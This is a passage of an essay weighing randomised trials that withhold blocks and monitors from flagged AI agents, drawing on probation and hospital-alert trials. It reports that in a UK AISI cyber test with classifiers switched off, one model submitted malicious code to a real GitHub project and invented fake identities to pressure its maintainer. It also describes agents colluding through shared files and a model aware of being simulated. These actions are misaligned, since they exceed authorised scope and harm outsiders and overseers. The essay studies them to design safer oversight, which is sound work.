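| Returned to prison | 24% | 15% | 21% | 15% |

On either calculation, intensive supervision raised technical violations far more than arrests. Technical violations were higher under intensive supervision at all eight sites, and the difference was statistically significant at four. No site had a statistically significant difference in arrests.

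Petersilia and Turner attribute the rise in technical violations to the programmes themselves, because people under closer supervision have more rules to break and more drug tests to fail. They also checked whether these violations were early signs of crime, which would have justified sending people back to prison for them. At the sites in California and Texas, people with technical violations were generally no more likely to be arrested for a new crime than people without them.

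The gap in technical violations was largest in Houston, where officers recorded them for 81% of people under intensive supervision and 33% of those under ordinary supervision. Arrest rates were closer, at 44% and 40%. By the end of the year, about 30% of the intensive group were in prison, compared with 18% of the ordinary group. The intensive group therefore probably had less time in which to be arrested, so similar arrest rates don't necessarily mean the groups behaved similarly.

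The arrest figures have a more basic weakness, which Petersilia and Turner acknowledge. An arrest shows that the authorities detected a crime, and closer supervision may help them detect more. People in the intensive programmes may have committed as many crimes as the others, or fewer. Conviction rates for these arrests did not differ between the groups, and CrimeSolutions, a US Justice Department website that summarises evaluations of crime programmes, reports no significant difference in reconvictions at the Dallas site. But convictions also depend on detection, so they don't show whether the groups committed different amounts of crime. Self-reports of crime might have helped, as they did in the juvenile trials.

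Another criticism is that the programmes were not very intensive, with meetings adding up to less than two hours a month. Participants in Macon, Georgia, met their officers 16.1 times a month and 42% were arrested, while those in Seattle met theirs only 3.4 times a month and 46% were arrested. The comparison between cities isn't randomised, but it gives no reason to think that more meetings would have changed the result. People in one California programme told interviewers that they were more likely to be caught for breaking their conditions than people on ordinary probation, but their arrest rate was 29%, against 27% for the control group.

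The Milwaukee trial went badly wrong because staff didn't follow the assignments. Judges and probation officers overrode many of them, and most newly convicted offenders went to prison whichever group they were in. Recorded arrest rates were 58% for intensive supervision and 3% for the control group, whose intended sentence was prison. People are rarely arrested for new crimes while in prison, just as an agent can't misbehave after its episode ends.

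Philadelphia later ran a trial with people whom officials had assessed as likely to commit serious crimes. Hyatt and Barnes (2017), in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Impact of Intensive Supervision*, compared 447 people under intensive supervision with 385 on standard probation. The intensive group had more restrictions, office meetings and home visits. According to CrimeSolutions, people were assigned to the groups between May 2010 and April 2011. It reports no significant difference between the groups in the share with a new criminal charge after one year, or in the average number of violent, serious, drug, property or sexual offences.

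In a summary for the London School of Economics, Hyatt and Barnes add that the two groups took a similar time to reoffend. However, people under closer supervision were more likely to violate their probation, go to prison or abscond (stop reporting to their officers). Extra rules and closer watching could explain the violations. Absconding may be a real change in behaviour, because a person who expects frequent checks has more reason to disappear, but an officer who visits often will also notice a disappearance sooner.

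A trial of this size could easily have missed a moderate effect on crime. If about 40% of each group faced a new charge, the 95% interval for the difference would extend nearly 7 percentage points either way. A reduction in crime could also have cancelled out an increase in detection. But police bring most new charges, and they don't necessarily watch someone more closely because a probation officer does, so a large hidden effect is less likely, though still possible.

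Together, the probation trials show that closer supervision reliably produces more recorded violations of the supervision rules. They provide no good evidence that it makes people commit more or fewer crimes. The dissertation *The Effects of Sanction Intensity on Criminal Conduct* similarly says earlier attempts to increase supervision had "mixed results at best".

### Showing doctors an alert

Trials of hospital alerts are closer to random withholding, because a computer identifies the same kind of case in both groups and only the response differs. Some of these alerts are for acute kidney injury, a sudden loss of kidney function. Hospitals can detect it automatically from a rise in creatinine, a waste product that healthy kidneys remove from the blood. An alert tells the patient's doctors about the rise, but they may already know or have no effective way to respond.

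Wilson and colleagues ran the first randomised trial of these alerts at the University of Pennsylvania. According to *A narrative review of the impact of interventions in acute kidney injury*, their software screened 23,364 adults and randomly assigned those with kidney injury to an alert (1,201 patients) or usual care (1,192). In the alert group, the doctor and pharmacist received a page with a link to treatment guidelines. In the usual-care group, doctors could still notice the problem themselves.

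The alerts did not improve outcomes. The odds of dialysis were 1.25 times as high in the alert group (95% interval 0.90 to 1.74), and the odds of death were 1.16 times as high (0.81 to 1.68). These intervals include both a modest benefit and a considerable harm. Doctors also managed kidney injury no differently when they received alerts, which is the most likely reason outcomes did not improve.

Uneven detection is a less serious problem here than in the trials of offenders. *For Whom the Bell Tolls*, a review for specialists in children's kidney disease, reports that doctors ordered the creatinine test equally often in both groups. Doctors also had no discretion over whether to record a death.

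Critics of the trial argue that an alert alone is too weak and should come with a set of recommended treatments. Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) tested that combination in *Automated Electronic Alert for the Care and Outcomes of Adults*, a randomised trial of 2,208 patients. Doctors diagnosed kidney injury and intervened more often, but patients did no better.

*Impact of an Electronic Alert in Combination with a Care Bundle*, a before-and-after comparison, had a more favourable result. It reported lower mortality at a South American teaching hospital after the hospital introduced alerts with recommended treatments. But it acknowledges that more patients in the later group stayed at the mildest stage of kidney injury, which may explain part of the fall. The treatment may have kept these patients from getting worse, or the hospital may have had milder cases in the later period.

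The pooled evidence is more encouraging than the individual trials, but still mixed. Chen, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Electronic Alert Systems for Patients With Acute Kidney Injury*, combined 13 studies with 41,837 patients. Alerts were not associated with fewer deaths, but patients whose doctors received them were less likely to get worse. Those doctors also recorded kidney injury more often, consulted more specialists and used more dialysis.

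Averages may hide important differences between hospitals and between patients. Wilson and colleagues repeated their trial in six American hospitals, and the results varied substantially between them. A later analysis of the original trial suggested that older patients, women and people with lower initial creatinine might benefit most. An AI company that runs agents in several departments could have the same problem, since an alert or a block may help in departments where staff know how to respond and do harm in others.

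### What carries over to AI agents

The human trials do not justify assuming that containment must provoke agents or must deter them. Sending people to court may have increased their offending slightly, closer supervision had no clear effect on crime, and the moderation studies on Facebook and Reddit found that people broke fewer rules after having a comment removed. The choice of outcome matters for agents as it does for people. If Petersilia and Turner had combined arrests and technical violations in a single rate, intensive supervision would have appeared to make people much more criminal. An operator who counts every later flag, including those for rules that apply only to contained agents, could make the same mistake.

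The explanations for the human results are harder to transfer to AI agents. Labelling theory concerns a person's reputation and friendships over months or years, but many agents start each episode with no memory of earlier ones. An effect that took a year to appear in teenagers therefore can't be used to predict what an agent will do in its next 20 actions.

Earlier agents may affect an agent that has no memory of them by changing the files it works with. Zhao and colleagues tested this with pairs of agents. One worked for up to seven steps, then a second agent that had not seen the conversation continued in the same workspace. The second agent did harm in 11.5% of these relays, compared with 17.8% when it started in a clean workspace. Both agents broke the rules in the same relay four times as often as would be expected if their behaviour were independent. Shared files could therefore cause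 interference between agents in a withholding trial.

Knowing about supervision in advance may also affect behaviour. Probationers know from the start that officers will check on them, whereas an agent may learn about a monitor only when the monitor blocks a command. When Zhao and colleagues announced the monitor in the agents' instructions, the agent gave up in 181 of 400 runs, more than predicted from their records of unannounced runs. A trial with a hidden monitor may therefore not show how agents behave when they know about it in advance.

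Researchers can copy agents and replay their episodes, which they can't do with human subjects. Zhao and colleagues saved the sandbox at the risky commands and reran only the episodes in which a refusal would have changed what happened. From these reruns, they predicted harm in 27.9% of episodes at the higher threshold and 15.8% at the lower one, and the live results were 28.8% and 16.5%. This is good evidence that replay can work, although the sandbox was much easier to copy than a company's live systems, and the agents weren't trying to evade oversight.

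Copying also limits what a trial can establish. The juvenile trials included thousands of different people, yet their results ranged from a large increase in reoffending to a large reduction. Three thousand episodes of one model may give a precise estimate for that model, but they include no variation between models, so they are weak evidence of how other models react to containment.

The result may not last long either. When Zhao and colleagues gave the same model the same inputs and random settings, it reproduced all of its recorded episodes, but a new model reproduced none of the 99 they tested. The new model might still respond to containment the same way on average, but nobody could tell from the old records. Human populations change too. The juvenile trials reported before 1990 found that court increased reoffending by 0.17, while the few later ones found no clear effect. That change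 took decades, but a company can replace the model behind all its agents in a day, and the operator would then need new evidence before relying on the old result.

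## Deciding whether the knowledge is worth the risk

A live trial lets some suspected agents act freely, and the company may replace the model behind them soon after it learns the result. To decide whether to run the trial, an operator can ask, in order, whether any result would change its policy, whether a safer test could answer the question, and how much harm withholding interventions would allow, and to whom. If no result would change the policy, or a safer test would do, the operator has no reason to let a flagged agent proceed.

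### Would any result change the policy?

Before planning a trial, the operator should write down what it would do after each plausible result. If it would keep the same block whatever the result, the trial would expose people to harm for no practical purpose.

A rough calculation can sometimes settle whether the experiment is worth the risk. Suppose one in five flagged actions is really unauthorised. Blocking 100 flagged actions then prevents 20 unauthorised ones. Even if every later attempt provoked by a block succeeded and did as much damage as one of those 20 would have, the blocks would have to provoke misbehaviour in 20 of the 100 episodes to cancel the benefit. An operator who considers an effect of 20 percentage points implausible already knows, without running the experiment, that it will keep blocking.

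A trial could more easily change the policy if the monitor is less accurate. If only one flag in 100 is correct, a provoking effect of one percentage point is enough to cancel the benefit. But a monitor that inaccurate probably needs replacing anyway, and reviewers can discover the problem by grading the actions it blocked.

An operator who is certain to keep the block may still be undecided about its details, such as whether to explain the denial or restrict the agent's network access afterwards. The operator can then withhold only the part it might change.

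### Could a safer test answer the question?

Replay and sham interventions can answer many questions about containment without leaving a suspected agent uncontained. A live trial is most useful for studying what these methods reproduce badly, such as the reactions of real users. The operator should be able to name the feature of live use that the trial needs and explain why these methods can't reproduce it.

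### Counting the harm

In the invented trial, the company withheld containment from 600 episodes and found later misbehaviour in 8% of them, compared with 12% of the contained ones. If one flag in five was correct, the company also let 120 unauthorised actions go through. Based on the 4-point difference, withholding containment prevented later misbehaviour in about 24 episodes. The interval of 1.5 to 6.5 points corresponds to between 9 and 39 episodes, so even the upper limit is far below 120.

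Comparing 24 with 120 still makes withholding look better than it is, because containment also stops later attempts. The table compares the 600 withheld episodes with what would probably have happened if the company had contained them, assuming containment stops later misbehaviour in 90% of the episodes where an agent attempts it.

| | 600 episodes withheld | Same 600 episodes contained |
|---|---|---|
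| Unauthorised flagged actions that run | 120 | 0 |
| Episodes with a later attempt | 48 | 72 |
| Episodes where a later attempt succeeds | up to 48 | about 7 |

Containment led to attempts at misbehaviour in 24 more episodes, but it prevented far more harm than it caused. An operator who looked only at the trial's main outcome might remove a safeguard that was working.

These counts give equal weight to every violation, though violations usually differ in seriousness. If we ignore the later attempts that containment stops, the 24 provoked violations outweigh the 120 correctly flagged actions only if they do more than five times as much damage on average. The table also leaves out the time that withholding saves users. The other 480 flags were false alarms, and if each mistaken block wastes five minutes of a user's time, letting those actions proceed saves 40 hours.

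The better remedy may be a different form of containment. Suppose a clearer denial blocks the same commands but reduces later misbehaviour from 12% to 8%. The company would then stop all 120 unauthorised actions and avoid the 24 episodes of later misbehaviour. This may be possible, because the customer-service agents that Sankar and colleagues tested made fewer repeated calls when the denial included the rule they had broken and a hint. The company could compare the two messages in a randomised trial without letting any flagged command run.

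The total also doesn't show who bears the harm. A company can accept damage to its own test files, and a user can agree to some risk in their own project, but neither can accept a risk for a stranger whose software or accounts the agent might reach.

### When relaxed safeguards reached outsiders

In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced AI models, ran a hacking exercise that affected people who had no part in it. Agents had to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, the institute had given them access to the open internet so that they could download tools as a human attacker would. It had also switched off the developers' cyber classifiers, which normally block dangerous requests, to measure the models' full capabilities.

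AISI found 19 actions beyond the scope of the test across 122 runs with seven models. Most came from Mythos 5, an Anthropic model that only selected organisations can use. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) gives the number of Mythos 5 runs that were affected.

| Model | Runs | Runs with out-of-scope actions | Out-of-scope actions |
|---|---|---|---|
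| Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

In the most serious run, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project on GitHub, then created fake identities to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused. A member of the public who suspected the code opened it in an isolated environment. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but acknowledged that harm was sometimes only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on the vigilance of people outside the test.

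The activity began on July 25, but AISI didn't notice it until July 28, when general security monitoring detected unusual network traffic. Staff then stopped every run within about an hour. AISI had no dedicated real-time monitoring for the exercise.

Every run had internet access and no classifiers, so there was no comparison group to show how the same agents would have behaved with the classifiers on. Other conditions also contributed, because errors in some prompts led agents to believe the task had no legitimate solution, and nobody had told the agents not to use the internet against real people. However, some agents overstepped even when they had everything they needed to solve the task as intended. The runs therefore show that harm can reach outsiders when safeguards are relaxed, but not how much of the behaviour the missing safeguards caused.

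An operator also can't rely on its experience with older models. The five other models took no out-of-scope actions, but by the rule of three, 44 clean runs are compatible with a true rate of up to about 7%. Mythos 5 took such actions in 21% of its runs. AISI admitted that it had judged open internet access acceptable for earlier models and had not revisited that judgement quickly enough.

Critics objected mainly to the lack of supervision. "You just don't test without monitoring," said Ciaran Martin, founding chief executive of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, in Scientific American's *AI agents went rogue again*. Melanie Mitchell, a professor at the Santa Fe Institute, argued that describing the agents as "going rogue" could obscure the human decisions that made the incident possible.

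Marius Hobbhahn, who runs the AI safety company Apollo Research, defended the experiment in the same article as "good science and reasonable practice". But he agreed with Martin that purpose-built monitoring should have been running from the start. Kanishka Narayan, the UK's AI minister, told The Indian Express that the actions had failed, that AISI had stopped them quickly and that the government had created AISI to find such behaviour. Their defence makes a convincing case for testing powerful models under permissive conditions, but it doesn't justify leaving those tests unmonitored while the agents can contact strangers.

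AISI later studied the incident without putting anyone at risk. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) stopped the record just before Mythos 5 submitted the malicious code. They edited the summary that an agent on a long task writes to keep track of its earlier work, then let the model continue for up to 50 turns. A simulator with no internet access produced the results of its commands.

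Mythos 5 attacked in every sample, even with 16 edits indicating that the maintainer was a real person unconnected to the test. When the researchers also added a section telling it not to attack, it did so in only 3 of 25 samples, which is useful evidence about how an agent might respond to a denial. Anthropic ran its own replays from one point in the transcript, and Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of them, compared with 0% to 13% for three other models, according to Kumari in *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test*.

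The follow-up also shows that asking an agent what it would do is not a reliable substitute for testing it. Six of the seven models that Järviniemi and colleagues tested often attacked in circumstances where, when asked directly, they said that attacking would harm real people. However, the researchers left GPT-6 Astra out of this part of the study because it was too aware of being in a simulation for them to trust the results. A model like that would be hard to study by replay, and its power would also make a live trial more dangerous.

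### Limits to set before the first random draw

If a live trial still seems justified, the operator can reduce the harm by restricting which flagged actions may proceed and for how long. The trial's plan should set these limits.

- Some categories should always lead to containment. They include using somebody else's password, changing live customer data, making payments, contacting outsiders, and switching off logs or monitors.
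- Every eligible action should be reversible, and the operator should test this by restoring a copy beforehand. A deleted file may be recoverable from a backup, but nobody can take back a private file once a stranger has read it.
- The agent should work in an isolated environment that can reach only the services its task needs. After the July incident, AISI (2026) concluded that a test environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected.
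- A ceiling should limit how many flagged agents are free at once. With 600 withheld episodes over five months, about four begin each day. If each lasts two hours and all occur within an eight-hour day, one agent is free at a time on average, so a ceiling of three would rarely interfere. When the trial reaches the ceiling, the software should contain new flags without a random draw and leave them out of the analysis.

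Delaying containment limits how long each agent stays free. If the main outcome covers the 20 actions after a flag, containment can begin with the twenty-first. Until then, a person can watch and apply the usual containment early if necessary. They should end the run only in an emergency, because a stopped run would make the withheld group look better than it should. An agent may issue 20 commands within a few minutes, so the software might have to add the same short pause between actions in both groups.

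The operator also needs stopping rules that depend on harm, not on the difference between the groups. For example, the operator could end the trial if any action affects an outsider or causes damage that the operator fails to reverse. It could pause the trial if the developer changes the model.

Under another rule, the operator could check the original estimate of harm against early results. If the operator expected 20 unauthorised actions in the first 100 withheld episodes and finds 35, the excess is unlikely to be due to chance. At that rate, the full trial would let through about 210 unauthorised actions instead of the expected 120.

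These rules work only if somebody learns of the harm in time. AISI took about an hour to stop its runs after the alert, but the agents had already been active for up to three days. The operator should rehearse a shutdown before the trial, including cutting off network access and cancelling passwords.

An independent body should be able to end the trial. Its members need access to the group assignments and harm reports, and their decision should bind the company even if it delays a product. A later review can't do this. For example, AISI has arranged for METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, to examine the July incident, but its review will come after the affected people have dealt with the agents.

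Strict limits make the trial slower and its result narrower. If only a quarter of the company's 600 monthly flags qualify, collecting 3,000 episodes would take 20 months instead of five, and the model would probably change before the trial ended. The result would also apply only to mild, reversible actions in isolated environments, since the operator would have no evidence about more dangerous actions.

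### Uncertainty, consent and the risk of not testing

Doctors usually justify a randomised trial by equipoise, which means that experts are uncertain which treatment is better. Assigning a patient to either group then doesn't knowingly give that patient worse care.

The argument works less well for withholding a block. An operator may not know whether containment provokes agents, yet have good reason to think containment does more good than harm overall. In the invented trial, the company could have predicted about 120 unauthorised actions before the trial began. Equipoise has to cover all the consequences of each option, not just the effect the trial measures. Equipoise is easier to defend when the operator blocks the command in both groups and compares two denial messages.

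In *Ethical considerations of use of hold-out sets in clinical prediction model management*, Chislett, Aslett and colleagues (2024) discuss holdout sets, in which a hospital withholds risk scores from some patients to keep its model accurate. They argue that equipoise can't usually justify this. If the score has proved useful, doctors already know that patients are better off with it, and if it isn't useful, the hospital has no reason to use it. They instead justify holdout sets on the grounds that a score deteriorates as medical practice changes, so giving it to everyone could eventually leave every patient with a worse one.

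This is a serious argument for accepting some individual risk, and a similar one applies to AI. An untested safeguard also puts everyone who uses it at risk. If containment raises the rate of later misbehaviour by 4 percentage points, it causes misbehaviour in about 288 episodes a year at a company with 7,200 annual flags, and the company's users haven't agreed to that either. Declining to run a trial can therefore leave users at risk too. But this argument supports a live trial only if safer tests can't answer the question, and an attempt that the software blocks is still different from an action that the company knowingly allows.

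Chislett and colleagues also point out that holdout sets tend to be more dangerous where they are more needed. When a score affects life-and-death decisions, an inaccurate one does great damage, so hospitals have a strong reason to keep it up to date, but withholding it is also most dangerous.

They compare two models. SPARRA predicts the risk of an emergency hospital admission in Scotland over the coming year, and family doctors use its predictions alongside much other information. Withholding these from a holdout set of patients is unlikely to cause immediate or serious harm, so they think it could be defensible. The Epic Sepsis Model estimates every 15 minutes whether a hospital patient is developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. A missed warning could be fatal, and they conclude that withholding the model would be a gross violation of research ethics, even with consent.

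Containment involves the same conflict. It would be very valuable to know whether blocking an attack on a production database provokes the agent to try something worse, but letting the attack proceed to find out would be unacceptable. The comparison with medicine may make withholding a block look safer than it is, because a patient without a score still has a doctor who can diagnose the problem and offer the same treatments, while an attack that isn't blocked may face no other barrier. Keeping the block but withholding closer monitoring is more like SPARRA.

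Consent can resolve part of the problem. An operator can tell users that its software will sometimes suppress a flag, ask who is willing to take part, and randomise only their episodes. It need not reveal which group an episode belongs to. Chislett and colleagues warn that volunteers are unlikely to represent all patients, which would bias a model trained only on their data. In a containment trial, both groups would be volunteers, so the comparison would still be fair, though the effect might differ among people who declined.

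A user's consent does not cover outsiders. The GitHub maintainer in the AISI incident had no relationship with the institute and no chance to refuse. An operator can't identify every outsider in advance, so the practical solution is to exclude any action that could affect them. Chislett and colleagues similarly insist that consent doesn't excuse serious risks to patients.

Even a well-designed trial may provoke objections. In *Objecting to experiments that compare two unobjectionable policies or treatments*, Meyer and colleagues (2019) found that people often disapproved of a randomised comparison even when they would have accepted either policy for everyone. Mislavsky, Dietvorst and Simonsohn disputed how general this is in *Critical Condition* (2020), finding that people disliked a corporate experiment no more than they disliked its worst option. Operators could therefore ask users about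 each option separately. If users accept both denial messages but dislike the random choice between them, the operator can explain why it needs randomisation. If they object to letting a flagged command run at all, they are objecting to a risk that a better explanation won't remove.

### Safety frameworks and law

Developers' safety commitments may restrict a trial. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework required models with high-risk capabilities to have safeguards that sufficiently reduced the risk before release. If a developer relies on containment as one of the safeguards that meet such a requirement, withholding it from a fifth of flagged episodes could break the commitment. The developer would have to show that the remaining protections were sufficient.

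A customer may also be unable to switch off the relevant safeguard. AISI could disable the cyber classifiers because Anthropic and OpenAI treated it as a trusted testing partner. A company that adds its own monitor to another developer's model can withhold that monitor's response, but it would need the developer's agreement to relax the filters built into the service.

Government guidance so far concentrates on test environments. *Securing AI testing environments*, which the Australian Signals Directorate published in November 2026, covers cyber tests of AI models, including tests with reduced or disabled safeguards, which it doesn't prohibit. It recommends limiting agents' permissions, giving them short-lived credentials that staff can quickly cancel, and testing emergency shutdowns, and it advises against relying only on prompts or a model's built-in safeguards. The guidance isn't law,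 and it excludes production environments, where a live withholding trial would take place.

The European Union's AI Act sets rules for testing high-risk systems, such as those that help choose job applicants, in real-world conditions before release. Providers generally need informed consent and a way to reverse or disregard the system's decisions. These rules don't cover most coding agents, which aren't classed as high-risk, or studies of agents a company has already released. Still, the two requirements closely match the limits a responsible operator would choose anyway.

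Ordinary rules on hacking, privacy and contracts still apply, whatever the experiment's purpose. GitHub confirmed that some of the agents' actions in July had violated its terms of service, although AISI had never intended them. An operator running a withholding trial would be in a weaker position, because it would have deliberately let the action proceed after its software flagged it.
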